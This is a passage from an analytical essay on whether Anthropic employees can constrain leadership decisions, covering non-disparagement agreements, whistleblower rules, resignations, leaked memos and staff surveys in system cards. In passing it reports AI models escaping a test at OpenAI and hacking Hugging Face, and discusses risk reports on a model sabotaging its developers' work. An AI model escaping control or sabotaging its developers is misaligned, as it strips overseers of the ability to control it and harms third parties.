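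None of this changed ordinary confidentiality obligations. The same former employee thought that confidentiality agreements discouraged criticism of AI companies more than non-disparagement clauses did, because they cover anything a person learned at the company. A non-disparagement clause adds a restriction only when the criticism rests on public information. If that is right, the 2024 release mostly restored people's freedom to state opinions. It did not free them to describe a meeting at which staff asked for a delay and leaders refused, and an outsider would need that kind of account to establish whether staff constrained a decision.

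### Canaries, and what silence means

Even when some former employees can't disclose that they are under an agreement, outsiders can learn something from those who say they aren't. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* takes its name from "warrant canaries". The US government sometimes orders a company to hand over customers' data and forbids it to mention the order. Some companies responded by stating on their websites that they had never received such an order. If one arrived, they could delete the statement, which would alert readers without breaking the ban.

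*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed that former staff who were free of the agreement should say so publicly. Each declaration would make the silence of the others a little more suspicious. How much more depends on how many free people bother to declare. Let *b* be the share of former employees whom a secret agreement still binds, and *d* the share of the remaining people who declare themselves free. If nobody lies, the probability that a silent person is bound is

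*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*)).

Take an invented company with 100 former employees, 30 of them bound.

| Free people who declare | Silent but free | Silent and bound | Chance that a silent person is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| 20% | 56 | 30 | 35% |
| 50% | 35 | 30 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 30 | 81% |

Silence is strong evidence that someone is bound by a non-disparagement agreement only when nearly everyone who isn't bound says so publicly. OpenAI had five announced releases among more than 500 possible signers, so one more person's silence was very weak evidence that they were still bound.

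A few people made such declarations about Anthropic in 2024. Some were current employees, including one who had reread his contract and found no such terms. But another commenter noted that OpenAI's current employees had not seen their agreement either, because the company only produced it when they left. Declarations from former employees are therefore much more informative.

One commenter suggested that a private contract could require the signer to deny that it exists, so even a declaration of having signed no such contract would prove little. This worry seems minor, because it is hard to imagine a company getting far with a lawsuit against someone for refusing to lie.

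McCandlish's statement made canaries less necessary at Anthropic. If signers are allowed to admit that they signed, a journalist can ask them. Someone who doesn't answer may not have heard about the permission or may not trust it, but could just as easily be busy. A declaration also covers only non-disparagement, so a person who truthfully says "I am free to criticise Anthropic" may still have to keep its internal discussions secret.

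Former employees have other reasons to stay silent, which would remain even if the company released them from their agreements. The METR researcher mentioned the informal power of AI companies, which can become less willing to collaborate with a critic, enforce confidentiality more strictly against them, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. She also thought many researchers want to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. Equity gives some former employees a financial reason to keep quiet.

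Some people are silent because they have no serious complaint. Once he was free to speak, Nanda wrote that he was broadly a fan of Anthropic and would consider going back. His main criticism was that the company seemed too willing to advance the most powerful AI systems and had not explained publicly why its position on this had changed. He had signed a secret agreement, but he had no scandal to reveal. However, he is only one person, and he left after six months, when Anthropic was small and had not yet released a product.

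Nanda also said that he had heard gossip about Anthropic's policy work but was not confident that he understood it. A technical researcher may never learn how leaders reached a decision about lobbying or a government contract. Silence from a hundred former engineers is weak evidence about such a decision if none of them was present when it was made.

### Anthropic's own rules

On 15 October 2024, about three months after the argument on LessWrong, Anthropic added a promise to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage employees, job candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. If it did offer an agreement with such a clause, the signer would be free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause existed. Version 3.4 of the policy, effective from 8 July 2026, repeats these commitments word for word.

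The promise deals directly with secret agreements. But Anthropic may still ask people not to criticise it on subjects other than safety, and the passage doesn't define a "safety concern". If a former employee complained that leaders had overruled staff about a military customer, someone would have to decide whether that counted. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying it out, makes judgement calls about its meaning. The passage also doesn't limit confidentiality clauses.

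Anthropic has a separate system for employees who believe the company is breaking the RSP. As an employee described it in 2024, staff could report anonymously through an outside platform, even after leaving the company, and use a password to return and answer questions. Reports went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then McCandlish. Staff could send complaints about him to the board, where Daniela Amodei handled them. Another commenter observed that an employee might not want to report Dario Amodei to his sister, and the employee who had described the system agreed to suggest adding another director.

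Anthropic announced on 24 March 2026 that it had expanded its reporting channels and added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might break the rules. Version 3.4 lets staff choose who receives a report, and the options include an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A report about that officer must reach at least one board member. The company promises to investigate reports, protect the people who make them from retaliation, and update the board every quarter.

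Outsiders will see little of this. The 2024 version committed Anthropic to publishing information about internal reports from time to time. Under version 3.4, if Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board and "may" tell the public.

### California's SB 53 and the federal bill

In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) argues that the law's protections fall short, but credits it with recognising that employees need a secure channel for their concerns and that companies should have to tell them their rights.

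The law prohibits developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop employees from reporting certain dangers. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model theft that leads to injuries. Many engineers would not qualify, and the definition doesn't mention former employees.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a "catastrophic risk", or that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules, for example by making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a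 few things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

The employee can take such a report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The protection doesn't cover telling a newspaper. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Outsiders ask the same counterfactual question about staff influence, but in these lawsuits the company, which has better information, has to answer it.

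These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary containing only anonymous, combined information. The public might learn that employees of AI companies filed a dozen reports in a year without learning which companies they worked for.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader measure, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025, and it went to the Senate committee that handles labor. If Congress enacts it as introduced, it will protect people who tell federal officials, members of Congress or their own managers that a company has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company broke no law.

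### When leaders lawfully overrule staff

In the earlier example, a researcher's leaders released a model two months before her team thought it was ready. Suppose they broke no law and said nothing misleading, and she wants people outside Anthropic to know.

| Rule | Whom she could tell | Would it cover her report? |
|---|---|---|
| RSP promise on non-disparagement | Anyone | It protects her opinion that the release was unsafe, but not confidential details of how leaders decided |
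| RSP reporting channel | Executives or directors | Probably not, because leaders followed the policy |
| SB 53 | State or federal authorities, and some colleagues | Only if she works on these risks and reasonably believes the release poses a specific, substantial danger of catastrophe |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if enacted as introduced | Federal officials, Congress or her managers | Possibly, if leaders failed to respond properly to a substantial danger |

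The channel under the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is little help because the policy lets leaders overrule staff. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's experts draft its main risk reports and colleagues comment on them, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They must send the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the trustees would probably learn that a team had objected, but the public might not.

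It's also unclear whether violating the RSP would break California law. SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework, and Anthropic lists a "Frontier Compliance Framework" alongside the RSP. If SB 53 applies only to that document, leaders could depart from the RSP without giving employees a violation to report.

Suppose the researcher's team had won, and the leaders had reluctantly delayed the model for two months. Staff would have constrained leadership, but she would have no danger or violation to report. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect her if she described how it happened, and her confidentiality agreement would still apply. She could publish the story only if Anthropic allowed it, and its leaders might not want to reveal that they had meant to release the model sooner.

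## Staff posts, resignations and leaked messages

Some Anthropic staff talk publicly about the company despite the limits in their contracts, and journalists have obtained some internal messages. An outsider needs to know who released each statement and why. A manager who praises Anthropic on a podcast chose to speak and probably owns shares in it. A leaked memo is more likely to be candid because its writer did not choose to publish it, but whoever leaked it picked it from among many. People also differ in what they could have seen.

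A source may show that staff disagree with leaders, that they can raise objections with leaders, or that a decision changed. Staff constrain leaders only if a decision changes, but nearly everything Anthropic's current and former staff have made public is evidence that staff disagree or can raise objections.

### Current staff who speak in public

Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, told the story of the employee who argued with Dario Amodei on Slack, a workplace messaging service. (One press report gave his surname as Avasarala.) According to the full interview, Lenny Rachitsky's *Anthropic’s $1B to $19B growth run* (2026), everyone at Anthropic can keep a "notebook" channel on Slack, which works like a private Twitter feed.

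Staff can challenge leaders in these notebooks, but leaders also post in them to spread their views as the company grows, so that new hires don't gradually change its direction. Avasare had recently posted about being comfortable with passing up money the company could make, and he said new engineers on his team learned from the post how Anthropic does things. If leaders succeed in passing on their beliefs, staff will have less to object to.

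Avasare also recalled a disagreement that Amodei won. In 2024, during Avasare's second week at the company, Amodei was pushing the more aggressive of the revenue plans for 2025. Colleagues were alarmed, but Amodei told them he thought revenue could go much higher. The aggressive forecast came true. Staff who saw the doubters proved wrong about revenue may be slower to contradict Amodei about other things.

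When Avasare discussed Anthropic's bet on coding in the interview, he said he had checked that Amodei had already talked about it publicly. An employee that careful is unlikely to reveal in an interview that leaders lost an argument unless the leaders have already admitted it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), was much blunter in September 2026. Jacob Coxon had just resigned, saying that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Hubinger agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track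 to get one.

Hubinger's 10% estimate is a personal guess about something that has never happened. He is much better placed to say whether a plan exists, because his job is to help produce one. He was taking some risk, since Anthropic was about two months from its stock market listing. But Anthropic itself warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan noted, so the admission that there was no plan was probably more awkward for the company than the estimate.

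A second Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, responded to Coxon in a personal capacity. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is true at Anthropic, its leaders don't need their staff to tell them that AI is dangerous, which makes shared beliefs a more likely explanation for any cautious decision. Marks added that companies keep building AI anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Staff and leaders could therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about how fast to build. Neither Marks nor Hubinger named a decision that staff and leaders had disagreed about in this way.

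### Private and public opinion

The economist Timur Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) uses the term "preference falsification" for misstating what one wants because of social pressure. The book uses the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Many people had privately opposed their governments for years, but each was waiting for others to go first.

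A small example, adapted from one of Kuran's, shows how quickly public criticism can spread. Ten researchers are worried about their company. One will criticise it publicly whatever the others do. The other nine will each speak only after a certain number of colleagues have: 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The first researcher speaks and nobody follows. Then one of the two who were waiting for two colleagues has a bad week at work and becomes willing to follow just one. She speaks, which makes two, so the next person speaks, and this continues until nine of the ten have spoken. An outsider would think that opinion at the company had turned, although only one person had become more willing to speak.

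After Coxon resigned, an Anthropic employee told colleagues in a group chat that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying", according to a New York Times story republished in the Irish Times. Hubinger and Marks posted under their own names, and so did researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Connor Leahy, who works for a group that lobbies for AI regulation, called it a dam breaking.

But employees' private opinions had probably changed too. In July, AI models escaped from a test at OpenAI and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Nine people told the New York Times that employees of several AI companies met afterwards to discuss what to do. Some of those who spoke in September may have done so because they had recently become frightened, rather than because they had become more willing to voice old concerns. The message about "what we've all been saying" suggests that the opinions were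 older, but it is one person's remark in a chat among colleagues who may have joined it because they agreed.

It also matters whom people hide their opinions from. If staff hide them from leaders, that could weaken constraint, because leaders can't give way to an objection they have neither heard nor guessed. Hiding fears from the public has little to do with constraint, and that is what Coxon described in his resignation thread, which the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ published in translation. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press but admit their fears in private.

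Former employees disagree about whether staff constrain leadership decisions. 凤凰网's *CEO还是“教主”？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, relays interviews from the magazine Wired. Some former employees remembered lively debate and leaders who took criticism seriously. Others said the sharpest criticism stayed in private group chats, and compared Amodei's regular talks to hearing a priest preach. Both accounts can be true in a company of thousands, and people who kept their criticism to group chats would have been the least likely to find out how leaders respond to it.

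Social pressure at Anthropic may also push people to exaggerate their worry. The same article cites a TIME report that interviewers asked applicants whether they would accept their shares becoming worthless if Anthropic withheld a product because it couldn't guarantee the product was safe. Anyone who wants the job can guess the right answer, so a count of employees who say they would support a costly delay could be too high.

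Staff also have a financial reason to be careful about what they say, because they own shares in the company. An employee who reveals that leaders ignored a warning may lower the value of her own stock and her friends' stock. Some staff have promised to give much of the money away. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, a writer who appears to work at the company described a legally binding pledge to give half of his or her equity to charity, and expected to donate most of the rest. Such a pledge reduces the personal gain from silence, but the donor may still want a high share price in order to give more.

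### Three resignations

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team until 9 February 2026, his last day. He published his farewell letter in *Why I Left Anthropic*. He wrote that he had achieved what he wanted there, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that the company had put into use. He also said he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, and that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He didn't say who applied the pressure or which decisions it affected. Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics".

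Others added specifics that were not in Sharma's letter. Armageddon Prose's *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns* said that Sharma had cited constant pressures to set aside safety concerns to keep a competitive edge. The letter mentions neither a competitive edge nor safety concerns at that point. He may well have meant something like that, but an outsider who relied on the blog would think a team leader had accused Anthropic of trading safety for market position.

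The most useful part of the letter is a footnote in which Sharma says he had written about the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, one titled *Strengthening our safety mission via internal transparency and accountability*. Confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them. He was also proud of his recent work on "internal transparency mechanisms". So he had used his access to propose changes, and some of them may have succeeded. About six weeks after he left, Anthropic expanded the channels staff can use to report breaches of its safety policy. His proposals could have contributed to that, or the company could have been planning it already, and the documents and the replies to them might show which.

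Jacob Coxon resigned on Tuesday 8 September, though Nolan reported that he announced it on the Monday. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that can improve itself. He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken the danger to heart, while Anthropic's staff understood it but believed they had to build such AI first because nobody else would act responsibly.

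Coxon's financial position makes him more credible than most critics. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He therefore had nothing to gain from exciting investors about the power of Anthropic's models, which is a common explanation for why AI researchers talk about extinction. He still had equity in OpenAI, so he might have stood to gain if Anthropic suffered, but he criticised OpenAI just as harshly.

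Coxon was at Anthropic for only four months, too short a time to see many decisions, and as a pretraining researcher he may not have been present when leaders decided about releases. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he worried about what competitive pressure would lead to later. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he disagreed with the company's whole strategy, but almost no evidence about any particular dispute between staff and leaders.

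Shaya Zarkesh had been at Anthropic much longer. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), dated 26 November and revised on 1 December, he wrote that he had joined in October 2024, risen to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and left about three months before writing. He was criticising the company a week after its listing, and he had earned some shares if they vested on the schedule Coxon described.

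Zarkesh believed that Anthropic selects altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. He thought this was part of the problem, because people convinced that their company is the most responsible one will also believe it must stay ahead, and then find it easier to justify compromises that keep it there. He became disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind. Over time, Anthropic had gone from being unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all, to planning to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, to seeing pushing the frontier forward as desirable.

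According to the Chinese technology site DoNews, Zarkesh gave the examples that Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions, and that it had planned to give up zero data retention, under which it keeps no copy of what some customers send, but then reversed the plan. Such reversals are rare in this material, but Zarkesh attributed this one to competition. He also credited Anthropic with real investments in safety, including delaying the pretraining of its next model.

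According to the same summary, Zarkesh realised only after he left how much this reasoning had shaped his own judgement. Everyone around him was clever, kind and biased in the same direction, so the bias was hard to see. This differs from preference falsification because Zarkesh wasn't hiding an objection while he worked at Anthropic; he had not fully formed it yet. Even an anonymous staff survey would have recorded him as more content than he later became. If his experience is common, staff and leaders may agree partly because working at Anthropic changes what staff think. Staff hired for their worries could then gradually stop being a check on leaders without anyone feeling silenced.

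### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of what unhappy members of an organisation can do. It distinguishes leaving (exit) from complaining in the hope of changing something (voice). People often try voice first, especially if they are loyal, and leave when it fails.

On this account, a resignation suggests that staff do not constrain leaders, since someone whose objections had worked would have had less reason to leave. This inference holds only if the person objected before resigning. Sharma's internal documents suggest that he did. Coxon told the New York Times that his decision was mostly gradual and emotional and that eventually something "snapped", which doesn't sound like the account of someone whose proposal had been rejected.

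Hirschman also argued that voice works better when leaders believe the person complaining might leave. Suppose that 20 researchers want a delay that would cost Anthropic $300 million, and that replacing each of them would cost $50 million. Losing all 20 would cost $1 billion, so leaders who care only about money should give way if they think each researcher is more than 30% likely to quit. If they put the chance at 20%, they will release the model on time. A well-publicised resignation would suggest that staff had lost that argument, but it might also raise the leaders' estimate to 40%, and the remaining researchers would then win the next argument without anyone leaving.

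The threat therefore works best when nobody has to carry it out. Coxon urged other researchers to call for different conditions. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff that same week, asked those who stayed to think about "how to use your leverage in staying".

Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman began from Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries because the customers who cared most about quality, and so were most likely to complain, had switched to lorries. If the most worried researchers leave Anthropic, those who remain will on average be less inclined to object. The wealth staff gained from the listing makes leaving easier, which strengthens any threat to resign but also makes the most worried researchers more likely to go.

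Leaders can weaken the effect of staff objections without punishing anyone. Hirschman described how Lyndon Johnson's administration gave officials who opposed the Vietnam War a recognised role as dissenters. This eased their consciences and let the president feel that he had heard both sides, but it also made their objections predictable, so colleagues could discount them in advance. A chief executive who encourages staff to argue with him on Slack may sincerely want to know when he is wrong, but the custom could still make objections easier to discount, as it did under Johnson. A podcast anecdote about a lively debate would sound the same whether or not the objections were discounted.

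Some people also stay because they think leaving would make things worse. Hirschman noticed that members can't fully exit an organisation that affects everybody, because they still live with what it does after they leave. A researcher who believes Anthropic is the most careful AI company, and that her departure would make it slightly less careful, has a reason to stay even after losing many arguments.

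### Who addresses whom in the leaks

Leaked and reported messages differ in direction. Only those that travel from staff to leaders can directly show staff trying to change a decision.

| Message | Sender | Audience | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo on the Pentagon dispute, February 2026 | Dario Amodei | Staff | Someone leaked it to The Information |
| Objection to a remark at a company meeting | An employee | Amodei, with other staff reading | Avasare described it on a podcast |
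| Group chats about Coxon, September 2026 | Staff | Other staff | The New York Times quoted them |
| Calls for a pause, September 2026 | Staff of several AI companies | Their top executives | Six people told the New York Times |

The best-known leak is a 1,600-word memo that Amodei sent his staff on Friday 27 February. It was about Anthropic's dispute with the US military, which the company was refusing to let use its models for domestic surveillance or to control autonomous weapons. The Information's *In Anthropic Feuds, the Personal Collides With the Political* says that the outlet broke the news of the memo the following Wednesday, and that Amodei had described OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in deeply unflattering terms. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job*, he also called President Trump a petty dictator. Albergotti's sources said the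 White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute, and that the memo encouraged it to go through with its threat to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Amodei apologised on the Thursday, saying the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views".

The memo is weak evidence that Amodei answers to his staff, even though he explained himself to them at length. He may have feared that they would object to how he was handling the dispute, but he may also have wanted to rally people who already agreed with him, or he may just have been angry. Albergotti pointed out that everyone at the company already knew how Amodei felt. The apology was a change of course, but Albergotti described it as an attempt to placate the White House, so it is evidence of outside pressure.

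The apology also makes the memo harder to use as evidence of what Amodei wanted. If he wrote the memo in haste, it exaggerates his real opinion. But he disowned it when the government could do his company serious damage, and Kuran would expect people under that kind of pressure to misstate their views. The memo is probably closer to what he felt that Friday, and the apology is probably better evidence of how he was prepared to act.

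The leaker's identity and motive are unknown. An employee who disliked the memo's tone might have leaked it, or one who admired it and wanted the public to read it. Either way, the leak does not show that staff opposed Amodei's policy towards the Pentagon.

The September chats are better evidence of what staff thought, because they were writing to each other and had little reason to impress outsiders. One wrote that Coxon "took the group chat public" and that this was a good thing. But the messages weren't written for Amodei, and staff who agree with each other in a chat put no pressure on him unless he hears of it.

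The New York Times based its story on a dozen employees of several companies, six of whom said that some AI workers were urging their leaders to stop developing the technology until it had proper safeguards. The story doesn't break that number down by company, so it is unclear how many Anthropic employees spoke to Anthropic's leaders or what they were told. Amodei published an essay that Saturday calling for slower progress. A separate test is needed to tell whether Coxon's resignation or the calls for a pause influenced it.

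Reporters have also described people with more formal power than staff failing to change Dario Amodei's mind. The Information's *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* begins with a meeting at which a director proposed a publicity campaign about the benefits of AI. Amodei rejected the idea, according to an attendee, and the campaign never happened. The article's reporters wrote that he had largely ignored advice from outside a tight inner circle. Most of Anthropic's staff are also outside that circle, but unlike a director, they could refuse to do the company's work. The story also came out through a meeting with investors and advisers, and the reporters described some investors as frustrated with him.

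### Checking where a report came from

The opening post of *Tech Worker Revolt* (KellyMartinez_Mod, 2024), a thread on a legal forum, claims that more than 900 Anthropic employees signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" to protest their company's contract with the Pentagon. Someone who claims to work at Anthropic adds that the signers were a majority of the technical staff. If this were true, it would be the strongest evidence of dissent in the company's history.

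The thread's details are inconsistent. It starts on 2 April 2024 but discusses two events from 2026, the American strikes on Iran on 28 February and a dispute with the Trump administration. Anthropic would have struggled to find 900 signers in April 2024, since it had only about 940 employees at the end of that year. Another participant, who claims to be an investor, values the company at $60 billion. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, according to the article on 凤凰网, and a sixteenfold rise in the three months after the strikes would be very hard to believe.

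Employees of Google and OpenAI wrote the real letter in support of Anthropic. They argued that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. Reece (2026) quoted from the letter on his blog on 27 February, the day before the strikes, so they could not have provoked it. Whoever wrote the thread attributed a letter with the same title to Anthropic's staff and presented support for the company's leaders as a revolt against them.

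Readers had other reasons to be cautious, even without the original. The supposed employees use pseudonyms, and nobody appears to have verified their identities. The site uses the page to advertise legal consultations at $125 for half an hour, so it benefits from dramatic threads, true or not. The opening post cites The Intercept and an Anthropic spokesperson for its claims about Claude's use in the strikes, but gives no quotation or link that a reader could check. A letter with 900 signers should have left traces elsewhere, such as named signatories and coverage by reporters who had seen the text.

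In August 2026, the technology blogger Brian Roemmele wrote that an early Anthropic investor had just told him morale among investors and employees was at its lowest point. Staff were supposedly complaining in private channels about increasingly distant leaders, and some felt trapped because leaving would mean giving up valuable shares. An article on 凤凰网 repeated the claims with the warning that they came from one anonymous investor through one blogger, and that Anthropic had not confirmed them.

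An investor is an odd source on staff morale. He might know a few employees, but he also has his own complaints about the leaders and could be attributing them to the staff. The rumour went from the employees to the investor, then to Roemmele and then to the article's writers before it reached a Chinese reader, and each of them could have exaggerated it. The article also listed experienced engineers who had recently joined Anthropic, but this is a weak rebuttal because new recruits don't know what morale is like until they arrive.

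Part of the rumour may be accurate. In September the New York Times quoted group chats in which Anthropic employees shared worries that Coxon had made public, and these chats resemble the private channels that Roemmele described. But Wired had also published former employees' accounts of private group chats. The investor may have read them, in which case the rumour is not independent confirmation that such chats existed. Chats about the dangers of AI are also different from complaints about management, so the claim that morale had collapsed still rests on the unnamed investor.

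### Whether leaks make leaders write less

Amodei has been unusually open with his staff. Fortune reported that he holds a meeting every two weeks where he speaks for an hour from a three- or four-page document, on subjects from product strategy to geopolitics, and that he answers employees' questions in a Slack channel. Heath (2026) wrote in *Dario's big leak* that Amodei's long messages "almost never leak". Heath could find only two that had, a note from the summer of 2025 about seeking investors in the Middle East and the memo about the Pentagon.

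The 2025 leak evidently didn't stop Amodei from writing candidly in February 2026. The second leak did more damage, and Albergotti thought Amodei might become more calculating as a result. A month later Avasare was still describing the notebook channels as open, though he may have recorded the interview earlier. Outsiders can't count the messages Amodei sent before and after March, and a count wouldn't show whether he had become more guarded.

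Even if staff had become no less loyal, the company's growth would give him reason to write less. If each reader of a memo had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance that somebody leaked it would be about 9% with 940 readers and about 41% with 5,300.

If leaders do write less, outsiders will see fewer and blander leaks, which they could easily mistake for a sign of less conflict inside the company. Staff would lose more than outsiders, because employees who learn of a plan only when Anthropic announces it can't object before leaders decide. A leak that embarrasses leaders into changing one decision could therefore make it harder for staff to influence the next one.

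## Safety reports, securities filings and outside evaluators

Anthropic publishes system cards, risk reports and securities filings under its own policy or the law, and staff contribute to most of them. These documents appear more regularly than leaked messages, which outsiders see only when somebody breaks a rule, but they are much less candid. To use one as evidence of staff influence, an outsider needs to know whether an employee's disagreement could have remained in the published version, and whether the employee raised it early enough to change anything.

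### Could Claude replace a junior researcher?

Until February 2026, one threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. A model that crossed it would need stronger safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, scored near the top of most of the automated tests for this ability, so Anthropic relied more on the opinions of staff who had used the model.

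Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes a survey of 16 employees on whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Two said it already could, three thought it probably would, and the other eleven disagreed.

Anthropic then contacted the five. Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to the company, each had been thinking of an easier or different standard, or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but expected such judgements to become more ambiguous with later models.

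Checking odd answers is reasonable, and the inconsistencies suggest that some of the five had misread the question. But Anthropic described no similar conversation with the eleven whose answers supported its conclusion. Suppose each of the 16 had a one in five chance of switching sides when questioned. Questioning only the five would leave an average of four people saying yes. Questioning everyone would leave about six, because about two of the eleven would switch to yes.

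The follow-up also shows that whoever ran the survey could identify the respondents. An employee who expects a colleague to ask about an inconvenient answer may give a more convenient one.

The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a similar survey of 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of being able to after three months' work on the supporting software. Anthropic did not question these respondents this time, but wrote that it suspected the numbers would fall if it did, as they had with the previous model.

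To Anthropic's credit, readers can therefore see some dissent in both cards, but it is less clear that dissent could have changed much. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage by its new frontier models, which was the main requirement for crossing the threshold. Five firm answers of "yes" would have embarrassed the company but might not have delayed the release. By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had rewritten the RSP and was asking whether the model sharply accelerated AI research as a whole, so the survey was only one input.

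The samples are also small. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers firmly believed that a model had crossed the line, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about 19% of the time.

Anthropic asked these employees what the model could do, not whether the company should release it. An employee can think Claude is far from able to replace a researcher and still want two more months of testing. A survey about the release, taken before the leaders announced their decision, would show whether the decision was contested.

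### Reviewers inside and outside

Evan Hubinger set up Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to look for flaws in the company's own safety work. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work or otherwise act against its developers' intentions in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the team's review alongside it, and METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, also reviewed the report.

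Both sets of reviewers accepted the overall conclusion but criticised parts of the argument for it. An adverse staff view can clearly appear in a review like this under the team's name. But Anthropic had released Opus 4 in May 2025, five months earlier, so the reviewers could not affect the release. They could still improve the next report or affect how the company used the model from then on.

The agreement between the two reviews is mildly reassuring. METR's staff don't report to Anthropic's leaders, so if they had found serious problems that the internal team missed or played down, outsiders would have reason to suspect that the team was under pressure. A single pair of reviews can't establish much, though. A long series would be more informative, especially if the internal team were sometimes harsher than METR.

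Published reviews probably also understate how much the reviewers first disagreed with the draft. When reviewers object to a claim in a draft, the writers sometimes accept the objection and remove the claim. An outsider would need the first draft to find those objections, because the final report shows only the ones that were not accepted.

Under the current RSP, staff feedback on the main risk reports goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so directors and trustees, unlike outsiders, can compare what staff wanted with what leaders decided.

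*Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard, names Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, as members of the board's safety and risk committee. Neither made his career in AI research. If a team told them that a test was too weak and the chief executive said it was adequate, they would probably need another expert to help them decide.

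### Shares that give employees a vote

Anthropic's listing gave employees their first formal votes as employees. The S-1's cover page describes Class E stock, which the company would authorise after the offering and issue to employees other than the co-founders. Anthropic (2026) announced the offering's closing on 20 November. Class E shares carry no right to dividends or sale proceeds, and holders can vote only on what Anthropic calls "certain limited matters".

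The cover page doesn't list those matters or the majorities they require. thezvi, who read the S-1 closely, came to these conclusions:

- Employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.
- The founders and the employees together can overrule the trust.
- Class E expires when Class F, the founders' controlling share, does.

The cover page is consistent with all of this but doesn't confirm it. The governing terms should be in the company's charter and its agreements with the trust and the founders. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists these documents among the filing's 33 exhibits. Until somebody checks thezvi's summary against them, it is one blogger's plausible interpretation of a complicated legal document.

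When Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details or showing that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If thezvi is right, employees now share in this kind of power.

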